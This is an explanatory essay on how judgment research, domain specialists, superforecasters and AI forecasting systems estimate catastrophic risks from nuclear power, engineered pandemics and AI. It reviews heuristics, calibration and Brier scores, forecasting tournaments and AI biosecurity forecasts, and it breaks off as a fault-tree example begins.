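# Judgment research and technical expertise in assessing catastrophic technology risks

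## What each kind of expert knows

Catastrophic risk assessment means estimating how likely a technology is to cause harm on a scale with few or no precedents, for example through a reactor accident that leaves a region uninhabitable, a pandemic that starts in a laboratory, or an AI system that its makers can no longer control. It draws on two kinds of knowledge. Domain specialists, such as reactor engineers, virologists and machine-learning researchers, know how the technology works and how it fails. Researchers in judgment and decision-making, a field rooted in psychology, economics and other disciplines, know how people estimate probabilities, what errors they tend to make and what helps them estimate better.

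Estimating how likely an engineered virus is to kill at least a tenth of humanity before 2100 takes several kinds of expertise. Some of the questions are technical, such as whether one virus can be both highly contagious and highly lethal or whether there is a trade-off between the two, how many laboratories could make it, and how long a vaccine would take. A virologist can answer these questions, or at least say which experiments would. Virology can't settle other questions, which call for expertise in judgment. These include which past events count as comparable (natural pandemics, laboratory leaks, weapons programmes), how much to infer from a record in which the event itself never occurs, and whether "very unlikely" means one in fifty or one in a million. A judgment researcher should also notice if a group's estimate rose because it spent the morning on one vivid scenario. How many people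 will want to release such a virus is a question for terrorism researchers and intelligence analysts, if for anyone, rather than for virologists or judgment researchers.

### The study of judgment

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff divides the field into three connected strands in *Judgment and decision making* (2010). Normative analysis identifies the best course of action given what the decision maker values, descriptive study compares what people actually do with that standard, and prescriptive intervention aims to narrow the gap. The field's founders, according to Fischhoff's *Decision Science* (2016), include John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who built formal models of rational choice, and Herbert Simon, who studied how people with limited time and knowledge cope with complex problems.

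In the virus example, normative research on judgment provides rules that any set of estimates must satisfy. The chance of a catastrophe before 2100 cannot be smaller than the chance of one before 2050, and new evidence should shift a belief by the amount Bayes' rule prescribes. Descriptive researchers ask people questions with known answers and look for patterns in their mistakes.

In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) gave some participants in a forecasting tournament about an hour of training, which halved their overconfidence over the following year. The gain was small in absolute terms because these forecasters were only about 3% overconfident on average to begin with. The training included advice to take the outside view, which means asking how often similar events have happened in similar circumstances. The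 inside view starts from the workings of the case at hand. For the virus, taking the inside view means tracing the steps from a laboratory bench to a pandemic, while taking the outside view means counting past pandemics and past laboratory escapes. Specialists are equipped to take the inside view but may need prompting to take the outside view.

The psychologist Gary Klein devised another intervention, the premortem. A team imagines that its plan has already ended in disaster, and each member takes two minutes to write down why. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein both like the method, for somewhat different reasons: it counters overconfidence, and it does so by using what team members know about their own project.

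### Four errors and the experiments behind them

Much of the descriptive work goes back to Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), they proposed that people use mental shortcuts, called heuristics, to replace the hard task of judging a probability with an easier one. These shortcuts usually work well but sometimes lead to large, predictable errors.

One shortcut is availability, judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one experiment, subjects heard a list of well-known men and women and then said which sex the list contained more of. They wrongly chose whichever sex had the more famous names. When a danger has never materialised, people have no examples to remember, so they judge it by how easily they can imagine it. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of an expedition, which seems very dangerous once someone has described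 all the ways it could go wrong, but safer than it is if nobody thinks of some of the real dangers.

To demonstrate anchoring, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 among subjects who saw a 10 and 45 among those who saw a 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect. In a risk assessment, the first number somebody mentions can act as the anchor.

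People also anchor on the parts of a compound event. Maya Bar-Hillel offered subjects bets on three events: a single draw with a 50% chance of success; seven red marbles in a row from a bag that is 90% red (0.9⁷, or about 48%); and at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that is 10% red (1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%). Most preferred seven in a row to the single draw, and the single draw to at least one red in seven, so they chose the worse bet both times. They started from the 90% or 10% chance of red on each draw and did not adjust far enough. Tversky and Kahneman apply this to complex systems such as nuclear reactors, which can fail through any one of many components. People who start from the small chance that a given component fails will underestimate the chance that the whole system does. The same habit makes people overestimate the chance of a disaster that requires a long chain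 of steps to go wrong.

Base-rate neglect is the failure to use the general frequency of something when given a description of a particular case. Tversky and Kahneman gave subjects short personality sketches and told them that the people described came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. They told other subjects, who read the same sketches, that the group had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a person is an engineer equal the odds in the group multiplied by the weight of the description. The description carries the same weight in both conditions, so the odds should differ by a factor of (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.4. The two sets of subjects gave essentially the same answers. Both answered 50% even for a sketch written to contain no useful information, about a married man of thirty who is well liked by his colleagues. Without a sketch, subjects used the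 70% and the 30% correctly.

The evidence on overconfidence comes from questions about quantities. Researchers asked people for a range that they were 98% sure contained the true figure. If they were well calibrated, the truth would fall outside the range 2% of the time. In most of the studies Tversky and Kahneman reviewed, it fell outside about 30% of the time, for both sophisticated and naive subjects.

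It is unclear how far such results carry over to an expert panel on pandemics. Lejarraga and Hertwig reviewed the field's experimental methods and argue that its negative view of human judgment may partly reflect a change of method, because the experiments that followed Tversky and Kahneman largely took learning out of the task. People who can practise and see results may do better. This is a serious objection for everyday judgment but a weaker one for global catastrophes, whose frequency nobody can learn through practice. Fischhoff's own caution matters more here. He writes that the principles of judgment are individually simple, but there are many of them, their triggers are subtle and their interactions are complex, so each decision needs its own research. An assessor who suspects availability or anchoring in a panel's estimate cannot tell from that alone how far to correct it, and often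 cannot tell in which direction.

### Why specialists and the public see risks differently

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues studied why the public fears some technologies that specialists consider fairly safe, with nuclear power the classic case. They had people rate many hazards on numerical scales, an approach called the psychometric model. Slovic concluded that the public and specialists mean different things by "risk". Specialists' ratings tend to follow expected deaths, while lay people also give weight to whether a hazard is new, whether those exposed chose it, and whether it inspires dread because it could kill many at once.

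In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) point to another pattern in this literature: people who see a technology as useful also tend to see it as safe. A drug or a reactor can be both very useful and very dangerous, so the pattern suggests that people often base their ratings of usefulness and safety on one overall attitude.

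Brauner and colleagues applied the model to AI. They asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public to rate short scenarios drawn from a set of 71, which ranged from "AI creates many jobs" to "AI considers humans as a threat". On the whole, the experts considered the scenarios more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. They also gave risk less weight relative to benefit when judging a scenario's overall value. This difference in weighting is about values, and giving the public more technical knowledge would not obviously remove it. Asking people to rate "the risk" therefore measures a mix of belief and attitude. To measure belief alone, assessors have to name an event and ask for its probability.

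### Researchers, analysts and forecasters

A "risk expert" may be a judgment researcher, a risk analyst or a superforecaster. Judgment researchers study how people estimate and decide. Risk analysts assess risks by breaking a system into parts, looking for failure data, combining the pieces with methods such as fault trees and writing up the result. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions that resolve within about a year. One person can belong to more than one of these groups. Fischhoff, for example, has been president of both the Society for Judgment and Decision Making and the Society for Risk Analysis, according to NNCTA's short biography *Baruch Fischhoff*.

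The skills are still separate, and knowing how judgment fails does not make a person's own estimates accurate. Some of the best evidence comes from the researchers themselves. In the 1950s Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but by his own account he felt as sure as before that he knew how each candidate would turn out. Kahneman and Klein recount that Kahneman's first study with Tversky tested expert methodologists and statisticians, two of whom had written statistics textbooks. Asked to choose sample sizes for realistic experiments, they relied on intuition and chose wrongly, although they knew the rules that would have given the right answer. Tversky and Kahneman add that psychologists often stay confident in their selection interviews even though they know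 the large literature on how poorly such interviews predict.

Fischhoff, himself a decision scientist, lists limited subject-matter expertise and poorly calibrated claims among the faults of applied decision science. A judgment researcher who gave a numerical answer to the virus question without consulting a virologist could be criticized for both.

### Calibration and the Brier score

One of the two standard ways to check whether someone judges probabilities well is to measure calibration, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated person gives a 10% chance, about one in ten happens. Tversky and Kahneman found that the direction of people's calibration errors could depend on how the question was asked. One group of subjects named values for 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking, choosing each value so that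 the truth had a 10% chance of lying beyond it. The truth lay beyond these values 24% of the time, so the group was overconfident. A second group saw the first group's median values for the same quantities and estimated the odds directly. They gave such events an average probability of 34%, but the events came true 26% of the time, so this group was too cautious.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, across all questions. An outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose three people forecast the same ten events, and one of the ten happens.

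| Forecast | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% for every event | (9 × 0.10² + 0.90²) ÷ 10 | 0.090 |
| 1% for every event | (9 × 0.01² + 0.99²) ÷ 10 | 0.098 |
| 60% for the event that happened, 5% for the rest | (9 × 0.05² + 0.40²) ÷ 10 | 0.018 |

The person who said 10% throughout was perfectly calibrated but scored much worse than the one who could tell which event was coming. Calibration is only part of accuracy, and domain knowledge often supplies the rest. Forecasters also get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. If someone believes the probability is p and reports q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is lowest when q equals p.

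For assessing catastrophes, the second row is worrying because that person was wrong by a factor of ten, yet the error worsened their score by less than a hundredth of a point. Suppose two people give probabilities of 10% and 1% for a catastrophe this century. If the century passes safely, their scores on that question will be 0.01 and 0.0001. A gap that small on a single question is almost no evidence of which of them was nearer the truth, and it would take decades to get.

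### When experience makes judgment reliable

If the estimates are so hard to score, it is natural to rely on the estimator's experience instead. Kahneman and Klein spent several years studying when that is reasonable. They expected to disagree, because Kahneman was known for demonstrating errors in judgment, while Klein had studied fire commanders who picked a good plan without comparing options. Klein's colleagues had also studied nurses who could spot a dangerous infection in a newborn before the blood test came back positive. Kahneman and Klein eventually agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the person must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. The person's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold.

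The psychologist James Shanteau had come to a similar view in a 1992 review of the professions, which Kahneman and Klein summarise. He found real expertise in livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, physicists, accountants and insurance analysts, among others. Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly despite long experience. The experts who did well worked on more predictable matters, got better feedback and mostly judged things that do not change while being judged. Practice alone is not enough, because experience can provide accurate feedback only if the task is itself predictable, as Larrick and Feiler write in *Expertise in Decision Making*.

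Weather forecasters are the usual example of good calibration. It rains on roughly 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance of rain. They make the same kind of forecast every day and know by the next whether it rained. Even they do better with routine rain and temperature than with hail. Physicians are the usual counterexample. They are too sure of many of their diagnoses because they may not find out when they are wrong, since a misdiagnosed patient may recover anyway or go to another doctor. In the worst cases, the feedback is misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and made his predictions come true.

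The contrast has more to do with the tasks than with the two professions. Physicians, nurses and auditors appear on both of Shanteau's lists because they are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. The danger is that specialists who are rightly confident in one task carry that confidence into a related task where it has no basis.

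Estimating the risk of a global catastrophe is close to each expert's field but outside what any of them has practised. Reactor engineers have seen pumps and valves fail and know how often it happens, and virologists have watched many viruses grow, but neither group has seen even one global catastrophe, let alone enough to learn what precedes them. Judgment researchers get feedback from students' answers to almanac questions and, like superforecasters, from forecasts about the next few months. Nobody has feedback on events that happen less than once a century. A statistical formula can't replace the experts, as it successfully does in approving personal loans, because building one requires a body of similar cases and a measurable outcome.

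Experts can still know something about these risks. Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, the answer that comes to mind without calculation. Their conditions are a strong reason to distrust a specialist's hunch that the chance is 5%, or a forecaster's hunch that it is 0.1%. They are a much weaker reason to distrust an estimate assembled from parts, if specialists get feedback on the parts and others can inspect how the parts were combined.

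### A judgment researcher on AI risk

David Mandel, a psychologist at Defence Research and Development Canada and York University, has approached AI through judgment research. *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception* (Mandel, 2023), then a preprint without peer review, compiles published forecasts and surveys about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with human-level ability across a wide range of tasks. Much of its material comes from Metaculus, an online platform where volunteers make forecasts and build a reputation for accuracy.

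His main finding is that people who make forecasts rank AI above the other large threats. In July 2023, Metaculus users gave a 41% chance that a global catastrophe, if one occurred, would be due to AI, compared with 33% for nuclear war, 27% for biotechnology, 5% for climate change or geoengineering and 3% for nanotechnology. Different numbers of people answered each question, and the five figures add up to 109%, which is impossible if a catastrophe has a single cause. The ranking may still be right, but the individual percentages are less reliable.

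A tournament run by Ezra Karger and colleagues produced the same ranking. Superforecasters gave a median of 0.38% for human extinction from AI by 2100 and 0.074% for extinction from nuclear technology. AI specialists gave 3% for AI, and nuclear specialists gave 0.55% for nuclear technology. Mandel observes that for both superforecasters and specialists, the AI figure is a little over five times the nuclear one. The specialists' AI figure, however, is about eight times the superforecasters'.

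Concern also rose quickly. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and July 2023, the median Metaculus probability that machines would match human intelligence by 2040 rose from 60% to 92%. Mandel remarks that such systems made the issue more salient to a wider public. Availability effects may therefore have contributed to the rise, but forecasters who had learned something real from ChatGPT would also have raised their estimates, and we can't tell from these data which explanation is right.

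The public was more worried than the experts about nuclear power, but Mandel finds that the two groups are close on AI. In a survey, 912 college graduates put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 2%, while AI specialists put it at 3%. Brauner and colleagues found that AI experts saw less risk than the public did, but they asked different questions. An expert can expect AI to be mostly beneficial across dozens of everyday uses and still put the chance of extinction at a few per cent.

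Mandel says that he is not estimating the actual risk, and that agreement between experts and the public does not show that either is right, since both may be overestimating it. He also explains that the estimates vary so much because AGI has no close reference class, so people reason from loose analogies. All of this is within a judgment researcher's competence. The preprint also contains technical claims, for instance that a system able to modify its own code would rapidly become far more intelligent than people, and that no adequate method exists to keep its goals in line with human ones. Mandel takes these claims from writers on AI, and his forecast and survey data cannot test them.

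## Choosing whose judgment to seek

Nobody has a track record of forecasting global catastrophes, so anyone assembling a panel has to judge specialists and generalists by how they have done on other questions. Most of those questions were about politics and resolved within about a year. A smaller set about technology has started to resolve since 2022, and these questions are closer to what a risk assessor wants to know.

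### Political specialists against simple rules

In the first large test, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 specialists between 1987 and 2003, on matters such as the stability of multi-ethnic states, growth in emerging markets and the risk of war between countries. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) later wrote in *Forecasting Tournaments* that the specialists were overconfident and struggled to beat even simple statistical models. In *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, Kokotajlo (2019) interprets the book's main chart more harshly, writing that many specialists did worse than random guessing and all of them did worse than simple algorithms, including ones that just extended the current trend. For events five years away, the specialists' accuracy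 fell towards chance.

The specialists also differed a good deal in how they reasoned and how well they forecast. The ones Tetlock called hedgehogs explained most events through one big idea and were impatient with doubters. The foxes drew on many small ideas, had doubts about their own forecasts, and scored better. Specialists with a strong wish for definite answers were especially likely to overstate how much better than chance they could predict long-range outcomes in their own field. An assessor who consults the most confident authority on a subject may therefore be choosing one of its worst forecasters.

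Tetlock had no group of proven generalists to compare with the specialists, so none of this shows that generalists would have done better. Leech and Yagudin (2022) set the book aside for that reason in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, their review of research on this question. Tetlock also had to promise participants anonymity, and there were no public winners or losers, so the specialists might have tried harder if they had had something at stake.

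### The Good Judgment Project

The first superforecasters came from a later tournament. From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, had five teams compete to assign the most accurate probabilities to hundreds of geopolitical questions. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. They recruited thousands of volunteers online and randomly assigned them to conditions such as forecasting with or without training, and alone or in teams.

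Tetlock and colleagues report that the project's best algorithms beat the simple average of an untrained control group by 60% and the other teams by 40%. They credit better recruits, training and more engaging working conditions with about 10% each. The statistical method of combining the forecasts added another 35% over an unweighted average, more than the other three put together.

Each year the project named the top 2% of its volunteers superforecasters and put them in teams together. According to Kokotajlo, roughly 70% of them made the top 2% again the following year, compared with about 2% if they had got there by luck alone. Over the four years, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary volunteers looking 100 days ahead. This is good evidence that some people are consistently better at forecasting than others.

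It is weaker evidence about catastrophes. Most of the questions were about events a month to a year away, and a superforecaster told Kokotajlo that the organisers chose questions with reasonable answers between 10% and 90%. People who can tell 30% from 60% do well on such questions, but answering them gives no practice in telling 1% from 0.01%.

The superforecasters were also not pure generalists, since they started with some knowledge of the subject. The most accurate volunteers scored higher than the rest on political knowledge, intelligence and open-mindedness, and they spent more time on their forecasts and revised them more often. A superforecaster who has never studied virology lacks such knowledge on a question about viruses, although hard work and good habits may partly make up for it.

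### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%?

The Good Judgment Project is best known for the claim that its superforecasters beat professional intelligence analysts by 30%, even though the analysts had access to classified material. David Ignatius reported the figure in a November 2013 *Washington Post* column, crediting it to a participant in the project. People who repeat it usually cite a study by Seth Goldstein, who managed the programme at IARPA, and his colleagues, but the comparison in that study was different.

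Goldstein and colleagues compared analysts' and volunteers' forecasts on 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. The analysts traded on the outcomes of events in an internal market, the Intelligence Community Prediction Market. An algorithm called All Surveys Logit pooled the survey answers of ordinary volunteers and superforecasters. It gave more weight to people with better records, more expertise and better psychological test results, then pushed the combined probability towards 0 or 1. The algorithm was 34.7% more accurate than the market, according to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler of Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts.

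The two sides differed in who made the forecasts and in how the researchers combined them, and the method of combining seems to explain much of the gap. Leech and Yagudin point out that the project also ran a prediction market for its volunteers, which did about as well as the analysts' market. The plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts. So the volunteers did better than the analysts, about the same or worse, depending on the method. Goldstein and colleagues picked the most accurate method after seeing the results, though they report that several others came within 2% of it.

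There was no pool made up only of superforecasters. Mellers and colleagues wrote in a 2017 article that there was. Leech and Yagudin made the same claim in their review, but corrected it after readers objected and Good Judgment confirmed that no such pool had existed.

Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler accept this but offer an indirect argument. The following year, the project ran a market for superforecasters alone, and its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the All Surveys Logit algorithm. If the two were equally good, and the algorithm was 34.7% better than the analysts' market, then the superforecasters probably beat the analysts when both groups traded in markets. This inference is reasonable, but it combines results from different years and different questions. It would also compare the top 2% of a large pool of volunteers with analysts whom nobody had selected for accuracy.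 The comparison would therefore show the value of selection, and analysts could be selected in the same way.

The analysts may not even have been acting as specialists. A commenter on the review, who had co-written a white paper on forecasting for government, noted that analysts have narrow fields while the tournament's questions ranged widely, so an expert on the politics of the Horn of Africa may have been betting on the price of the rouble. It is also uncertain how well the analysts' market represents their ordinary work. Stastny and Lehner had reported that the market was more accurate than traditional intelligence reports, which seldom state probabilities. To score the reports, they asked five analysts to infer the probability each one implied. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market...*, disputes the result. The readers' scores for the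 inferred forecasts correlated almost perfectly (0.98) with their scores for their own personal forecasts, so the exercise may have measured the readers' own forecasting ability more than the accuracy of the reports.

Without the 30% claim, little direct evidence remains. Leech and Yagudin found surprisingly few studies that compare skilled generalists with specialists. In the best of them, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally. Only one study, an unpublished extension of another, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of specialists, and the forecasters did about 3% better.

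### The 2022 tournament, three years on

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, by Ezra Karger and colleagues, produced the extinction estimates in Mandel's preprint and also included short-run questions about technology. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it between June and October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and specialists. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, and the Institute scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025).

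The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, reports that superforecasters and specialists answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

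The two groups tied overall but made different mistakes. The table shows the probability each group assigned to results that AI systems later achieved, and each group's median forecast for two climate technologies.

| Question | What happened | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, a test of competition mathematics | AI score far above expectations | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | AI score far above expectations | 7.2% | 25% |
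| QuALITY, questions about long texts | AI score far above expectations | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | AI reached it in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $7.50 per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, 2024 | 0.01 million tonnes | 0.32 million | 0.60 million |

Superforecasters expected less change than specialists did in every row. This made them more accurate on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress, and less accurate on AI, where both expected too little. The average tie between the groups therefore depends on the mix of subjects. Specialists would probably have been more accurate overall if more of the questions had been about AI, and superforecasters if more had been about climate technology.

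Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two mechanical rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Leech and Yagudin had been 95% confident that good forecasters beat simple models. The institute attributes the rules' success partly to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasters. There is weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat trend extrapolation.

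So far, short-run accuracy has not shown whose long-run estimates to trust, though Karger and colleagues had hoped it would. The correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. The most accurate quarter were not consistently more or less worried than the least accurate quarter. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030.

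From 2021 to 2023, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, tracked forecasts of AI test scores by superforecasters and machine-learning researchers. Both groups underestimated progress at first, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), and some scores were at the far upper end of what they had thought possible. By the second year, the machine-learning researchers' forecasts were better calibrated, while the superforecasters' were still too low. Specialists may have made better use of the feedback because they could see why the scores had risen.

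### Why scores cannot settle rare risks

Resolved questions can help rank forecasters on moderately likely events. On rare events, scores take far too long to separate good forecasters from bad ones. Suppose specialists give each of 100 comparable, independent events a 3% chance, and superforecasters give each a 0.4% chance. These figures are close to the two groups' medians for human extinction from AI by 2100.

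Suppose none of the 100 events occurs. The chance of this was 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, if the specialists were right, and 0.996¹⁰⁰, or about 67%, if the superforecasters were. The result is about 14 times as likely under the superforecasters' figure, so someone who initially thought the two groups equally likely to be right should be about 93% confident in the superforecasters. This is fairly strong evidence, but it requires 100 comparable events.

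Brier scores make the problem worse. If exactly one of the 100 events occurs, the average score is 0.0103 for the specialists and 0.0099 for the superforecasters, and lower is better. The specialists score better only if at least two events occur. If the true chance of each event is 3%, one or none will occur about 19% of the time, and the superforecasters will then get the better score even though their estimate was too low by a factor of more than seven.

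In a quiet period, people who give low probabilities to all dramatic events tend to score best, whether or not they have good reasons. This is partly why the no-change rule did well in the 2022 tournament. A catastrophe is 7.5 times as likely under a 3% forecast as under a 0.4% forecast, so a single one would count much more heavily in favor of the higher forecast, although nobody would be left to update the scores after extinction.

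Assessors can score forecasts of smaller, more frequent events that bear on a catastrophe, such as what an AI system will be able to do next year. They then have to assume that skill at those forecasts carries over to forecasting the catastrophe itself. The missing correlation in the 2022 tournament gives little support for that assumption.

### Forecasts of biological risk from AI

Some risks span two technical fields, and a specialist in one may be close to a layperson in the other. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) faced this problem in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Its researchers asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity, and 22 superforecasters, for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose. They then asked how that chance would change if AI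 systems acquired certain abilities.

The median specialist gave 0.3%, or 1.5% if an AI system could match the best team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The superforecasters gave similar answers. Most participants did not expect AI to do this until after 2030, but in April 2025 the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model already could.

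Taken at face value, the specialists' answers now implied a risk of 1.5%, five times as high as the one they had given. Despite their knowledge of biology, they had misjudged how fast language models were improving, and the superforecasters did no better. No test score can confirm that 1.5% is a sensible figure. The participants also thought that precautions would greatly reduce the risk. The median specialist put it at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-specialists to make influenza virus, but at 0.4% if AI companies also secured their models against misuse and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders.

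*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* (Parry, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a later study, had the opposite result. It collected forecasts of a randomised trial by the nonprofit Active Site, which gave 153 novices eight weeks to try laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use the language models available in mid-2025. In the internet-only group, 6.6% completed all three core tasks, compared with 5.2% in the group with language models, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

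| Median forecast of the share completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents, including 30 biosecurity specialists | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, were the least accurate. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for beginners, but the study did not test that explanation. The groups were small, the differences were not statistically significant, and a single trial provides only one outcome for each condition. Still, the ranking of the groups held in more than three quarters of the resamplings that Parry and colleagues ran.

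Together, the two studies suggest that forecasters can underestimate how well an AI system will do on a test and overestimate how much the same kind of system will help a person do laboratory work. A panel that raised all its estimates to correct the first error would have made the second worse.

The respondents in the later study also gave a median estimate of 0.3% for a human-caused outbreak in 2028, although AI had already passed the virology test, which earlier respondents had said would raise the risk to 1.5%. The comparison is loose because the later respondents were a different sample answering a slightly broader question. Still, it is a reason to be careful with conditional forecasts, since people may not update their estimate to the number they gave once the condition comes true.

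### AI systems as forecasters

An assessor can now also ask an AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench scores AI systems on a changing set of questions and compares them with superforecasters. In late 2025 the institute reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the best system in its sample had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). By July 2026 the gap had more or less closed. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

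Good Judgment disputes the comparison. In *Not So Fast*, the company objects that the superforecasters' score comes from a single exercise in 2024, while AI systems keep improving and answer different questions. The institute adjusts the scores for difficulty, but each adjustment adds uncertainty. Superforecasters quoted in an earlier post, *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, add that many questions are about weather, sport and financial data, where access to data matters more than judgment. They also say that, with new entries every two weeks, one will eventually beat the superforecasters' score by luck. These objections are fair, though Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which should address the most serious of the objections.

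Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and entrants see the current market price before they answer them. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared forecasters with that price. Of the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard in August 2026, 442 did worse than the price, and none did reliably better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. The superforecasters' median and one AI system came close. Copying the price would therefore have beaten most forecasters, but there is no informed price to copy for a catastrophe later this century.

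AI systems have also done well in open competition. On 5 September 2026 one of them won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time, and others came second and fifth (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose writer works with a company that builds such systems, considers such tournament results closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests. He thinks the systems' main advantage is that they can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week, so they can base almost every part of a forecast on historical base rates.

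This is useful to a panel on catastrophic risk even if the system's final probability is inaccurate. That probability deserves more suspicion, because AI systems have succeeded on the same kind of short-run questions that superforecasters became known for. Much of risk assessment also consists of conditional questions, such as how likely an epidemic would be if a certain safeguard were in place. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier and found them significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Researchers there expect gradual improvement but still think the systems trail the best superforecasters.

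### Matching the judges to the question

The choice should start from the question rather than from any group's reputation. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a paper on an AI forecasting system, notes that forecasting skill does not necessarily transfer between domains and that even specialists are often poor forecasters in their own field. A scored record on similar questions is stronger evidence than a professorship or superforecaster status.

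For quantities that change slowly and have a long history, such as the number of laboratory accidents reported each year, an assessor should first extend the trend. Anyone who proposes a different number ought to explain why. Superforecasters and AI systems are well suited to this work because it is mostly finding comparable cases and keeping adjustments small.

The panel needs people who work with the technology if it is moving fast. Superforecasters' habit of expecting little change made their AI forecasts worse, and Steinhardt's experiment suggests that the habit persisted after a year of results. Each part of the question also needs its own specialists, so a forecast about engineered viruses and AI needs both virologists and machine-learning researchers. Estimates of what novices can do in a laboratory should draw on data from trials like Active Site's, since the virologists' experience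 seems to have misled them on this.

The most useful specialists have made numerical forecasts and had them scored. Few have done so, but it may not be hard to train more. Leech and Yagudin give a one-in-three chance that expertise, basic training and a willingness to forecast regularly are enough to match the best forecasters. They give a 40% chance that, in complex fields such as machine learning, it is worth looking for capable practitioners who enjoy forecasting instead of relying on generalists.

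The size of the panel also matters. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast improved on individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups of participants. An assessor with a fixed budget would usually do better to ask ten competent people of either kind than to search for the best one.

Neither the specialists nor the superforecasters have a record of estimating the probability of catastrophe that would justify leaving out the other group. The specialists' estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters', so inviting only one group largely determines the answer.

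## Modelling how the catastrophe could happen

Probabilistic risk assessment uses what specialists know about the parts of a system, such as how often its pumps and valves fail, to estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened. Analysts break the accident into component events, give each event a probability and combine the probabilities according to how the events are logically connected. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) traces the method's rise to the Apollo space programme, after which the nuclear, chemical and waste industries adopted it. It is the main way technical specialists take the inside view, but its estimates cover only the failures that analysts thought to include.

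### A small fault tree and event tree

Suppose an analyst wants to know how often a reactor's core will melt because the plant loses its outside electricity supply. Shutting the reactor down stops the chain reaction, but the fuel keeps producing heat, so the cooling pumps still need power. The numbers in this example are invented.

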